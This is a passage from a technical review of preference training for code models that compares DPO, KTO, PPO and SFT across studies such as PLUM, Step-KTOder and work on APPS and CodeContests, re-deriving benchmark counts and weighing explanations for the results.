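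Model family does not explain the pattern. The three DeepSeek descendants did no better with programs from DeepSeek-Coder-33B than with programs from Codestral, and for CodeQwen1.5, programs from its relative Qwen2.5-Coder ranked third of four.

A more plausible reason is that OSS-Instruct questions are easy enough for small models to solve many of them, so the shared "pass" label hides most of a stronger model's advantage. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers some support from general-purpose training. It used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which both answers came from weak models. That model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the same model trained on pairs with much stronger preferred answers. On this view, the model learns mainly from the difference between the better and worse answers. A weak model's failures would provide that difference just as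 well as a strong model's, and a weak model produces more of them.

### Mutated programs as negatives

The mutation runs kept the policy's own passing programs and replaced only the failing ones. To make the replacements, a script parsed each correct Python program into a syntax tree and changed each eligible point with some probability. It could negate a condition, swap two arguments of the same type, shift a loop's range by one, remove error handling or alter a return value. The script then checked the syntax and turned the tree back into text.

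All four models finished 0.3 to 4.9 points below where they had started. Zhang and colleagues conclude that negatives should be natural and ideally on-policy. But something in these runs made the models worse, and unlikely negatives should mostly have little effect. In the five-program example of the previous section, pushing down a program that the policy almost never wrote barely affected anything else.

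Wrong labels are one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues describe checking the mutants' syntax but not running tests on them, and some mutants must still be correct. For instance, swapping the arguments of max(a, b) changes nothing, and neither does removing error handling that is never used. A short program may also be left unchanged. If each eligible point were mutated with probability 0.3, a program with two such points would stay the same 49% of the time. Training would then try to make the same program both more and less likely.

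Even a correctly labelled mutant is nearly a copy of a passing program, so making the mutant less likely can make the original less likely too. Style may also be a problem, because Python's standard syntax tree discards comments and layout. If the script used it, the mutants would have lost any comments in the originals, and a model could learn to tell passing from failing programs by their comments. The result is good evidence against making negatives this way, but much weaker evidence about off-policy failures in general.

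Another experiment shows that on-policy negatives are not always useful. Zhang and colleagues kept the same passing programs but limited the failing ones to programs that would not run. This was worse than standard PLUM in most cases and sometimes worse than no training. A model presumably learns more about correctness from a program that runs and gives a wrong answer than from one that does not run.

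### Imitating the policy's own passing programs

If PLUM worked mainly because the policy wrote its own training programs, SFT on the passing ones should work nearly as well as KTO. Zhang and colleagues tested this on six models, using the same passing programs as KTO. The two additional models are versions of OpenCodeInterpreter, one built on DeepSeek-Coder and the other on CodeLlama.

| Model | Start | SFT on own passing programs | DPO | KTO |
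|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter (DeepSeek) | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter (CodeLlama) | 64.9 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 65.9 |

(For DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct with DPO, Zhang and colleagues print an average of 77.4, but the four benchmark scores average 74.9.)

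SFT improved two models and made four worse. KTO scored higher than SFT on every model, by 0.7 to 7.7 points. Both methods trained on the same passing programs, so the difference must come from the failing programs, the form of the loss or the training settings.

The failing programs are the most obvious explanation for the gap between KTO and SFT, but the previous section showed that at the start of training, contrasting successes with failures pushes a policy in the same average direction as imitating the successes. A gap of several points must therefore develop later. KTO's updates fade once a program's log-ratio is far from the reference point, while SFT keeps raising the probability of the same programs on every pass. The SFT run also looks badly tuned, since the score dropped 6.7 points after the model trained on its own correct programs. The learning rate that Zhang and colleagues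 give is for KTO, and the forgetting experiments showed how much a poor choice can damage SFT.

PLUM also compares KTO with SFT on the solutions supplied with the questions, starting from three base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The two methods differ both in who wrote the training programs and in the loss. SFT on the supplied solutions raised DeepSeek-Coder-Base from 53.5 to 58.4, while KTO on the model's own programs raised it to 59.3. CodeQwen-Base rose from 57.5 to 65.7 with SFT and 67.7 with KTO, and StarCoder2-Base rose from 41.3 to 47.1 with SFT and 48.9 with KTO. (The last figure is again the average of the four benchmarks, since the printed average, 62.2, is higher than any of them.) SFT thus achieved about four-fifths of KTO's improvement without sampling programs or running tests.

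### Sampling again during training

In the runs described so far, the policy generated its programs only once. The iterative runs split the questions into chunks, and after training on some chunks, the policy generates programs for later ones with its updated weights. Both versions use the policy's own programs, so the comparison concerns policy lag and fresh sampling.

Zhang and colleagues tested the results on LeetCode problems. The benchmark, from the DeepSeek-Coder paper, has 180 contest problems, of which 44 are hard, so each hard problem is worth 2.3 percentage points. Converting the percentages back into problems solved gives:

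| Training | CodeQwen1.5: hard | CodeQwen1.5: all | Magicoder-DS: hard | Magicoder-DS: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 61 | 4 | 35 |
| DPO, programs sampled once | 7 | 66 | 6 | 40 |
| DPO, iterative | 8 | 67 | 5 | 42 |
| KTO, programs sampled once | 5 | 64 | 4 | 41 |
| KTO, iterative | 8 | 67 | 5 | 41 |

The iterative runs solved one, three, two and zero more problems than the corresponding runs that trained only once. On hard problems, the differences were one, three, minus one and one. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that online learning is better, but differences this small could come from the chance success or failure of a few programs. Training once on the policy's own programs had already added three to six problems.

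### What else changed with the source

Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure for every source, which holds GPT-4's help constant. But the datasets still differ depending on which model wrote the programs, including in which questions remain. Datasets from the larger models probably kept more of the difficult questions, which should have given those models an advantage as sources.

The balance of passing and failing programs may have worked against the stronger sources. In 20 tries at a question, a source that succeeds 90% of the time supplies 18 passing programs and 2 failing ones, while a source that succeeds 40% of the time supplies 8 and 12. Zhang and colleagues kept KTO's "desirable-to-undesirable ratio" at 1. Since KTO used all the programs, this probably means that each passing program had the same weight as each failing one, so passing programs would outweigh failing ones nine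 to one in the strong source's dataset. The rule from Ethayarajh and colleagues would instead give each passing program between a ninth and a sixth of a failing one's weight. If the ratio refers to equal numbers of passing and failing programs, the strong source is left with 4 usable programs for that question and the weak one with 16. Under either reading, a capable model's programs could look less useful for training than they are.

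The variety of the programs could matter too. Twenty programs from a confident model may be nearly identical, while a weaker model may fail in many different ways. The published comparison does not control for variety, the number of programs or the questions they cover, so its small gaps cannot be attributed to authorship alone.

The comparison of sources also covers only easy problems, for which the policy can usually generate a passing program itself. An outside source should help most on contest problems, which are harder, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare sources on them. On LiveCodeBench, they report relative gains of 2% to 84% over the starting models but did not compare PLUM with other sources. They also repeated the on-policy procedure with CodeContests problems for training, sampling more heavily to collect as many passing and failing programs as before. HumanEval and MBPP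 scores barely changed. With KTO, Magicoder-S-DS stayed at 71.9 and Magicoder-DS went from 66.1 to 66.0, though gains on contest problems would not necessarily show up on those benchmarks. Nechnech and colleagues later ran a more controlled comparison on DeepSeek-Coder, using the same problems and tests for both sources.

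## DeepSeek-Coder trained on its own programs and on Qwen's

Nechnech and colleagues compared fewer sources of programs than PLUM did, but kept more of the other conditions the same. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct on its own programs and, in a separate run, on programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from another family. The largest gap between the two runs on any benchmark was four problems out of 268, in favour of the run that used DeepSeek-Coder's own programs.

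This comparison is in an appendix. The paper mainly presents Step-KTOder, a training method that labels each function in a program as well as the whole program. The appendix tests both Step-KTOder and ordinary KTO.

### Labelling each function

The method adapts *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to judge every step of a solution to a mathematics problem. A program has no standard division into steps, so Nechnech and colleagues use its functions as the steps.

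The problems come from APPS and TACO, two collections of programming problems, and each has a reference solution. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, splits each solution into several functions. Discarding the new versions that fail the original tests leaves 5,018 problems, with an average of 2.8 functions each. The same model then generates test inputs for every function, and running the reference version gives the expected outputs. About 83% of the testable functions have at least one valid test.

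Deleting the function bodies leaves a skeleton of names, inputs and descriptions. The model being trained receives the problem and the skeleton and fills in all the bodies eight times at temperature 0.4. The original tests determine the label of each complete program. To label a single function, a script inserts it into the reference program and runs the function's tests there, so mistakes elsewhere in the model's program cannot affect the result.

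Nechnech and colleagues keep at most one passing and one failing program from the eight for each problem, preferring those with the most informative function labels. DPO requires both kinds. If each of the 5,018 problems supplied at least one of DeepSeek-Coder's 6,573 programs, only about 1,555 problems supplied both.

The loss for a program with n functions is

L = L_KTO(program) + (1/n) Σᵢ L_KTO(function i)

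Each term in the sum has the same form as the KTO loss in the Background section, but its log-ratio covers only the tokens of one function. Functions without valid tests add nothing to the sum. If fewer than two functions have tests, the method uses the whole-program loss alone.

### A program with one wrong function

Suppose a problem asks for the k most common words in a text, and the skeleton has four functions. Three are helpers: one splits the text into words, one counts the words and one sorts the counts. The main function comes last, calls the helpers and returns the first k words. The model writes the helpers correctly, but its main function returns only k − 1 words. The program fails the original tests. In the function tests, the helpers pass and the main function fails.

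Ordinary KTO makes the whole program less likely, including the correct helpers. At the first update, when every log-ratio is zero, it pushes the log-ratios of all four functions down equally. If this push has size 1, the function-level term at the default settings adds a push of 0.25, upwards for the helpers and downwards for the main function. The total push is still downwards for all four, at 0.75 for each helper and 1.25 for the main function.

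Function labels help more if the problem also has a passing program that begins with the same three helpers. Under ordinary KTO, the passing program pushes the helpers up as much as the failing one pushes them down. With function labels, the passing program pushes them up by 1.25 and the failing one pushes them down by 0.75, a net gain of 0.5.

This only works if the labels identify the faulty function. To check, Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs with both good and bad functions and replaced the bad ones with their reference versions, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed their tests repaired 1.2%.

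A function can also fail its tests inside a program that passes. In one solution to a task-scheduling problem, a function ignored a lower limit on its answer, and the original tests missed the mistake. Such cases seem useful for training. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored these conflicting labels while training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score on BigCodeBench Hard fell from 12.8% to 11.5%, the same as with ordinary KTO.

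### Swapping the source

For the off-policy runs, the Qwen model filled in the same skeletons, and the same tests labelled its programs. Each problem contributes at most one passing and one failing program, which prevents the extreme imbalances possible in PLUM. The amount of data was probably similar too, since Nechnech and colleagues got 6,422 programs from the Qwen model's attempts when they trained it on its own programs.

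However, DeepSeek-Coder wrote only the function bodies in its "own" programs. A Qwen model had already chosen how to divide each solution into functions and what to name them. The two sets of programs were therefore more alike than if each model had written its own from scratch, so the comparison may understate how much it matters which model wrote them. The problems were also fairly easy, because the method needs solutions that divide neatly into functions. None came from the hardest levels of APPS or TACO, where programs from another model should help most.

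The table gives the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding, followed by the number of problems in brackets.

| Benchmark (problems) | Starting model | KTO, own programs | KTO, Qwen's programs | Step-KTOder, own programs | Step-KTOder, Qwen's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164) | 79.9 (131) | 79.3 (130) | 80.5 (132) | 79.9 (131) | 80.5 (132) |
| HumanEval+ (164) | 71.3 (117) | 72.6 (119) | 73.5 (120 or 121) | 73.2 (120) | 73.5 (120 or 121) |
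| MBPP (378) | 74.6 (282) | 74.9 (283) | 74.9 (283) | 75.4 (285) | 75.1 (284) |
| MBPP+ (378) | 64.0 (242) | 64.0 (242) | 64.0 (242) | 64.8 (245) | 64.8 (245) |
| BigCodeBench Full (1,140) | 34.2 (390) | 34.7 (396) | 34.5 (393) | 34.7 (396) | 34.7 (396) |
| BigCodeBench Hard (148) | 10.8 (16) | 12.2 (18) | 11.5 (17) | 12.8 (19) | 12.2 (18) |
| LiveCodeBench (268) | 12.7 (34) | 12.7 (34) | 11.2 (30) | 13.1 (35) | 12.7 (34) |

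(No whole number of problems out of 164 gives 73.5%.)

The counts depend on the sizes of the benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) lists 148 tasks in the hard subset. Each task needs more than two software libraries, and more than half of the models tested failed it. For LiveCodeBench, Nechnech and colleagues used the problems added in releases 4 and 5. The benchmark's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *LiveCodeBench*, lists 612 problems up to release 3 and 880 up to release 5, so these two releases added 268. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports 443 problems in releases 4 to 6, and *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports 175 in release 6 alone, which also leaves 268 for releases 4 and 5.

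When trained on Qwen's programs instead of its own, DeepSeek-Coder solved one fewer BigCodeBench Hard task with either loss. On LiveCodeBench it solved four fewer problems with KTO and one fewer with Step-KTOder, while on HumanEval it solved two more with KTO and one more with Step-KTOder. Counting each problem once, the table covers 1,950 problems, of which DeepSeek-Coder solved 837 before training. KTO raised this to 843 with its own programs and 838 with Qwen's. Step-KTOder raised it to 847 with its own and 846 with Qwen's.

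Function labels thus made slightly more difference than the source of the programs, since Step-KTOder on Qwen's programs solved more problems than KTO on DeepSeek-Coder's own. But all these differences are tiny. (The paper's headline gains of up to 27% are relative increases on low scores like these.)

### Could the differences be chance?

Each result in the swap comes from a single training run. The best available guide to chance variation is another experiment in the same paper, in which Nechnech and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different random seeds. With KTO, the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.6 percentage points (1.6 problems) on LiveCodeBench and 0.4 points (0.6 of a task) on BigCodeBench Hard.

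If DeepSeek-Coder varies by the same amount, the difference between two single runs on LiveCodeBench has a standard deviation of about 2.3 problems. The four-problem drop is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is suggestive but could well be chance. The one-problem drop with Step-KTOder and the one-task difference on BigCodeBench Hard with KTO are both well within normal variation. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and they probably all used the same training programs. Sampling new programs from each source would add variation.

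Other training choices can affect results far more than the source of the training programs. When Nechnech and colleagues increased the weight on failing programs from 1 to 2.5 for the Qwen model, its LiveCodeBench score with Step-KTOder fell from 12.7% to 4.9%, or 21 fewer problems solved.

### Are log-ratios less reliable for another model's programs?

Nechnech and colleagues attribute the drop on BigCodeBench Hard to noisy log-ratios, which they argue are unreliable for programs unlike those the reference model would write. A log-ratio sums contributions from every token, so errors accumulate more over a long program than over a single function. This would explain why Step-KTOder lost less on LiveCodeBench. For example, if the errors on different tokens were independent, a function a quarter as long as its program would have half as much noise.

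*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, makes a more extreme version of the argument, stating that the log-ratio becomes infinite as the reference model's probability for a response approaches zero. This would happen only if the policy's probability did not shrink as well. Every log-ratio starts at zero, however unlikely the program, so any noise has to develop during training, which lasted only about 400 updates for DeepSeek-Coder.

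Nechnech and colleagues do not report the log-ratios or the probabilities DeepSeek-Coder assigned to each set of programs. Researchers could first measure those probabilities. Sun and colleagues did so for chat models, and found that every model assigned higher probability to its own answers than to outside ones. The gap may be smaller for programs that fill in the same skeleton. Researchers could then split Qwen's programs by whether DeepSeek-Coder assigns them high or low probability, match the two groups for length and difficulty, and train on each separately. If the explanation is right, training on the low-probability group should give worse results, and that group's log-ratios should separate passing programs from failing ones less well.

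Another possibility is that training on Qwen's programs made DeepSeek-Coder a little more like Qwen. Before any training, the Qwen model was better on HumanEval (86.0% against 79.9%) but worse on BigCodeBench Hard (10.1% against 10.8%) and LiveCodeBench (10.0% against 12.7%). DeepSeek-Coder's scores moved in the same directions. BigCodeBench Full does not fit this pattern, because Qwen was better there but its programs gave no advantage. Nechnech and colleagues suggest that the HumanEval gain came from a broader range of problems in Qwen's data, but both models worked on the same set of problems. Repeating the swap with a source model that beats DeepSeek-Coder on LiveCodeBench would help to separate the explanations, because noisy log-ratios should still lower DeepSeek-Coder's score there, whereas imitation should raise it.

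Some separate evidence suggests that short spans make outside programs more useful. In *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build 59,000 preference pairs by debugging programs until they passed. Their method, Target-DPO, lowers the probability of only the lines in the failing program that debugging changed. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, ordinary DPO on these pairs left the average score over nine measures at 45.5, while Target-DPO raised it to 48.8. For CodeQwen1.5, ordinary DPO lowered the average from 49.3 to 47.0, while Target-DPO raised it to 52.5. Less noise in the log-ratios could explain these results. Another possible explanation is that the two programs in each pair were nearly identical, which causes trouble for ordinary DPO regardless of their source.

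Nechnech and colleagues also trained their DeepSeek-Coder model with Target-DPO. It then solved 30 LiveCodeBench problems, four fewer than before training and the same number as after KTO on Qwen's programs. This is weak evidence against training on outside programs, because Nechnech and colleagues used a twentieth of the learning rate that Wu and colleagues used for models of similar size.

### Reference solutions as extra passing programs

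When Nechnech and colleagues trained the two small Qwen models, they added all 5,018 reference solutions as passing programs, which made up about 44% of the data. They left these out for DeepSeek-Coder because "adding off-policy samples degrades performance", and cite as evidence the experiment that replaced all of DeepSeek-Coder's programs with Qwen's. But that experiment did not test adding outside programs to DeepSeek-Coder's own. The reference solutions also differ from Qwen's programs because they all pass their tests and are not limited to problems that a 3-billion-parameter model can solve.

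Outside programs did not obviously harm the Qwen models. With Step-KTOder, the 3-billion-parameter model improved from 10.1% to 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 10.0% to 12.7% on LiveCodeBench, larger gains than DeepSeek-Coder made on either benchmark. A Qwen model had rewritten the reference solutions, which may have made them easier for another Qwen model to learn from, although in PLUM, programs from a related model had no clear advantage. Training both models with and without the reference solutions would show whether those solutions help.

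Lin and colleagues used reference solutions more selectively in their work on mathematics. In each round of training, the current model attempted every problem eight times, and the researchers added the reference solution only if all eight attempts failed. The model therefore learned from its own correct answers when it had any, and from reference solutions otherwise.

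## APPS and CodeContests: where DPO failed and PPO succeeded

Nechnech and colleagues found that training DeepSeek-Coder on Qwen's programs instead of its own changed its results by at most four problems on any benchmark. Xu and colleagues found far larger effects in 2024, when they trained Code Llama models on competition problems. Their largest model solved 15.2% of the CodeContests test problems after SFT. This fell to zero with DPO on human programs and to 3.2% with DPO on the model's own programs, but rose to 22.4% with PPO. The models date from 2023 and the scores are outdated, but the result still matters because DPO lowered the score even when it used the model's own programs, labelled by tests.

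### Training and results

Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters using SFT, then applied DPO or PPO. In PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for the policy's drift from the reference model. The policy generated 512 programs at a time and was updated on them in four smaller batches, so its training data were never more than a few updates old.

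For iterative DPO on APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, which were labelled by running the tests. If none passed, a correct solution from the dataset was used as the passing program.

The table gives pass@5 on the APPS test problems as percentages. The last column is the average across the three levels, weighted by the number of problems in each (1,000, 3,000 and 1,000).

| Model | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
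|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.5 |

Iterative DPO scored below SFT at every model size and difficulty level. PPO made the smallest model slightly worse but improved the middle one by 2.4 points and the largest by 6.9. A larger model succeeds more often, so it has more rewarded programs to learn from. That may not fully explain the difference, since the largest SFT model scored only 3.4 points higher than the smallest.

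On CodeContests, Xu and colleagues trained only the 34-billion-parameter model. They also ran ordinary DPO on the correct and incorrect human submissions included in the dataset. They measured performance with 10@1k, using the example tests in each problem statement to help choose the ten programs to submit.

| Training | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
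| DPO on human submissions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

SFT solved 25 of the 165 test problems, iterative DPO about 5, and PPO 37 (22.4%). The best AlphaCode system, with 41 billion parameters, had scored 16.4%.

### The collapse on human programs

After one pass over the human submissions, the DPO model wrote many "meaningless code snippets". Xu and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which constrains only the programs that appear in pairs. In their example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero, and the only training pair prefers the first response to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two. PPO could not learn this policy, because its penalty for diverging from the reference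 model would be infinite.

This shows only that the loss permits such an outcome, and training may not produce it. If each response had its own logit, as in the earlier five-program example, a step on this pair would never give the third response any probability. But in a real network, the shared weights can move probability to programs outside the pairs. Ordinary DPO also never samples from the policy, so unlike PPO it cannot correct a model that has begun to write nonsense.

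The failure is consistent with the case against off-policy pairs, but training on human programs is not harmful in itself. AlphaCode learned from human submissions in the same dataset by imitating them, with each labelled as correct or incorrect. Other off-policy pairs have also done much less damage. Miao and colleagues used DPO to train CodeQwen1.5 and DeepSeek-Coder on their own test-labelled programs and on each other's. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, CodeQwen1.5 gained 3.7 points from its own programs and 2.2 from DeepSeek-Coder's. DeepSeek-Coder gained 2.3 points from its own and lost 0.6 with CodeQwen1.5's.

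DPO's performance may therefore depend on how much the pairs differ from what the model would write. In a further test on APPS, Xu and colleagues changed the 13-billion-parameter reference model from the SFT version to the original pretrained one, which was less likely to generate programs like those in the pairs. Average pass@5 dropped from 12.8% to 0.24% with DPO, but only from 15.1% to 13.8% with PPO.

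### Whose programs were in the iterative pairs?

The iterative DPO result is harder to reconcile with the claim that on-policy data is the key. The policy wrote the programs and tests labelled them, providing what Xu and colleagues call nearly perfect feedback, but the model still got worse. Taken at face value, this means that on-policy programs and good labels are not enough, so the objective or its settings must matter too.

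However, many of the APPS pairs were only half on-policy, because their passing program came from the dataset rather than the model. The SFT models solved between 11% and 15% of the test problems in five attempts. If they did equally well on the training problems, 85% to 89% of the pairs contained a passing program from the dataset. The true share was probably lower, because SFT had presumably trained the models on solutions to these problems, but it could easily have been more than half.

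If people wrote most of the passing programs in such pairs and the policy wrote all the failing ones, the policy's habits, such as its variable names or layout, predict failure. DPO can then reduce its loss by making the policy's usual style less likely, along with correct programs written in that style. Xu and colleagues do not say whether the iterative runs on CodeContests also used human solutions for problems the policy had not solved. The need would have been even greater there because the policy solved so few problems.

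The labels were also imperfect. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) counted an average of only 5.16 tests per APPS training problem in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, few enough for some wrong programs to pass. But PPO used the same tests, so weak tests alone cannot explain why DPO failed and PPO succeeded.

### How much PPO depended on its settings

PPO did not work well at first either. Xu and colleagues started from a plain version with batches of 64 programs and added three changes one after another. The table gives the results for the 34-billion-parameter model, with pass@5 on APPS weighted as before.

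| Training | APPS, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| + large batches | 18.7 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 21.5 | 21.4 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard scale. The moving reference model is a running average of the policy's recent weights, so the penalty limits drift from recent versions of the policy rather than from its starting point.

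On APPS, plain PPO scored far below iterative DPO (5.3 against 13.2), even though it learned from fresh programs written by its own policy. Changing PPO's settings raised its score by about 16 points, twice its final lead over iterative DPO. PPO therefore needed tuning as well as fresh on-policy data to beat iterative DPO.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best result. They also varied β between 0.05 and 0.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but average pass@5 on APPS stayed between 12.0% and 12.6%, just below the SFT model's 12.7%. They report only one learning rate for DPO, 10⁻⁶, and trained for one pass over the data because DPO was making the models worse. They ran PPO for 16 passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. If PPO sampled one program per training problem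 on each pass, it learned from about 80,000 programs on APPS, whereas each round of iterative DPO had about 25,000 to choose from.

Miao and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about PPO and DPO. They argued that PPO is poorly suited to code because its rewards are too coarse. CodeRL, for example, gives a reward of −1 to any program that does not compile, whether it has one syntax error or twenty. They said that DPO learns finer distinctions, and showed that its log-ratios differ between two wrong programs that get the same reward. But they did not run PPO, and a difference in log-ratios does not show that the better program has the higher one. PPO also worked for Xu and colleagues with a reward of 10 or 0, which is coarser than CodeRL's.

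### Where DPO on a model's own programs helped

DPO has improved a Code Llama model elsewhere, so the model family does not explain the failure. Miao and colleagues used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Instruct on pairs of its own programs, and its average over the same four easy benchmarks rose from 43.0 to 45.3. SFT on only the passing programs lowered the average from 43.0 to 41.9.

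Jiao and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they also trained and tested on APPS. They started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5-Instruct and used SFT to train it on GPT-4o solutions that passed the APPS tests. They then sampled ten programs per problem from the resulting policy and trained it with DPO on pairs of those programs.

They were mainly interested in problems without tests. For these, a language model writes inputs, the policy's ten programs run on each input, and the most common output becomes the expected one. If six programs print 7, two print 8 and two crash, the expected output is 7. Some of these tests are wrong, so a program does not have to pass them all. In the first round of DPO, the better program in a pair had to pass at least half the tests, and its pass rate had to exceed the other's by more than 0.6. A program that passes nine of ten tests could therefore be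 paired with one that passes two, but not with one that passes four.

Jiao and colleagues also used a version of DPO that compares the beginnings of programs. The policy completes each beginning three times, and the share of successful completions measures how promising that beginning is. The table gives pass@1.

| Training | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| DPO, APPS's own tests | 16.3 | 22.9 |
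| DPO, majority-vote tests | 16.8 | 24.2 |
| DPO on beginnings, majority-vote tests | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Second round, with Magicoder problems added | 18.0 | 23.7 |
| Third round, with xCodeEval problems added | 19.1 | 24.3 |

The majority-vote tests worked slightly better than the real ones, although only 63% of them agreed with a known correct solution in the first round. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of majority-vote tests, about ten per problem. When they used no more of these than there were real tests, the scores fell to 14.8 on APPS and 21.1 on LiveCodeBench, below the SFT model. So DPO on a model's own programs can also fail here if the labels are poor enough.

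The row with APPS's own tests is the most relevant to the earlier failure. One round of ordinary DPO gained 0.9 points on APPS, or about 45 of its 5,000 test problems, and nothing on LiveCodeBench. It gained on interview and competition problems but lost 1.6 points on introductory ones. The 13-billion-parameter Code Llama lost 0.7 points on APPS overall, so the two results are fairly close despite their opposite signs. Most of the later improvement came with more tests, more problems and training on beginnings.

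*Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on a family of 8-billion-parameter models, describes much heavier sampling. After SFT on about 3 million examples, the model wrote hundreds of responses to each chosen prompt, and a sandbox ran them against generated tests. ByteDance then built about 20,000 preference pairs for DPO, focusing on difficult examples. The finished model scored 24.7% on recent LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 17.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and 23.5% for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning.

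This shows that DPO on a model's own programs can be part of a successful recipe, but *Seed-Coder* gives no scores from before the DPO stage, so we can't tell how much DPO added. ByteDance also trained a separate reasoning model with GRPO and reported that this raised LiveCodeBench pass@1 from 39.0% to 53.6%.

### What could explain the opposite outcomes

| | Xu and colleagues, APPS | Jiao and colleagues, APPS's own tests | Jiao and colleagues, later rounds | *Seed-Coder* |
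|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Code Llama after SFT | DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5 after SFT | Model from the previous round | 8B model after SFT |
| Programs per problem | 5 | 10 | 10 | Hundreds |
| If the policy never succeeds | Dataset solution | No pair | No pair | Not reported |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Not reported |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
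| Added likelihood term | None described | None | Weight 0.2 | Not reported |
| Rounds | Not reported | 1 | 2 more | Not reported |

The starting model is a strong candidate for explaining the difference in results. Jiao and colleagues' SFT model solved 15.4% of APPS with one program per problem, more than the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved with five programs per problem. It could therefore supply passing programs for more problems. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) also found that results depended heavily on the model. It tested DPO and a related method on five older code models, and changes in functional performance ranged from a 42% relative gain for Llama-3-8B to a 40% loss for CodeLlama-7B. When training started from instruction-tuned models, scores on functional tasks improved only 51% of the time.

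Sivapiran and Uddin suggest that getting worse during SFT is a warning sign, because models that did so tended to end up worse after preference training. This sign would not have predicted the failure on APPS, where SFT had raised the smallest Code Llama's average pass@5 from 3.5% to 11.2%.

Pair selection is at least as plausible an explanation, and its effect depends on the number of samples. If a policy solves a problem once in 100 tries, five samples include a correct program 5% of the time, ten samples 10% and 300 samples 95%. With hundreds of samples, the policy can therefore supply both programs in a pair even on hard problems. With five, the choice is usually between using an outside solution and having no pair. A simple test would be to train the same model with and without the outside solutions, but none of these studies did so.

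An added likelihood term rewards the policy directly for making the passing program more probable:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y⁺|x)

This counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both programs. Jiao and colleagues set α to 0.2 in later rounds, but their first gain with ordinary DPO came with α at zero, so that gain did not depend on the term. They did not repeat the later rounds without it. A different β is an unlikely explanation because changing β made little difference for Code Llama. The learning rate remains untested.

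A first gain did not require extra rounds either. In PLUM, sampling again during training solved at most three more LeetCode problems. The later rounds in Jiao and colleagues also added new problems, so fresh sampling alone cannot explain their gains. They consider new problems important because repeated training on the same set runs out of useful ones, as the policy learns to solve the moderately hard problems and still gets no pairs from the hardest. Xu and colleagues also describe resetting the reference model each round in their iterative DPO, so this step does not distinguish the studies.

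The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. Jiao and colleagues and Miao and colleagues report pass@1, whereas Xu and colleagues report pass@5 and 10@1k. Suppose a policy solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 60% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while pass@5 falls from 0.67 to 0.49. Small losses on APPS could therefore hide a gain in pass@1. The collapse on CodeContests could not hide such a gain, and PPO raised scores on the same measures.

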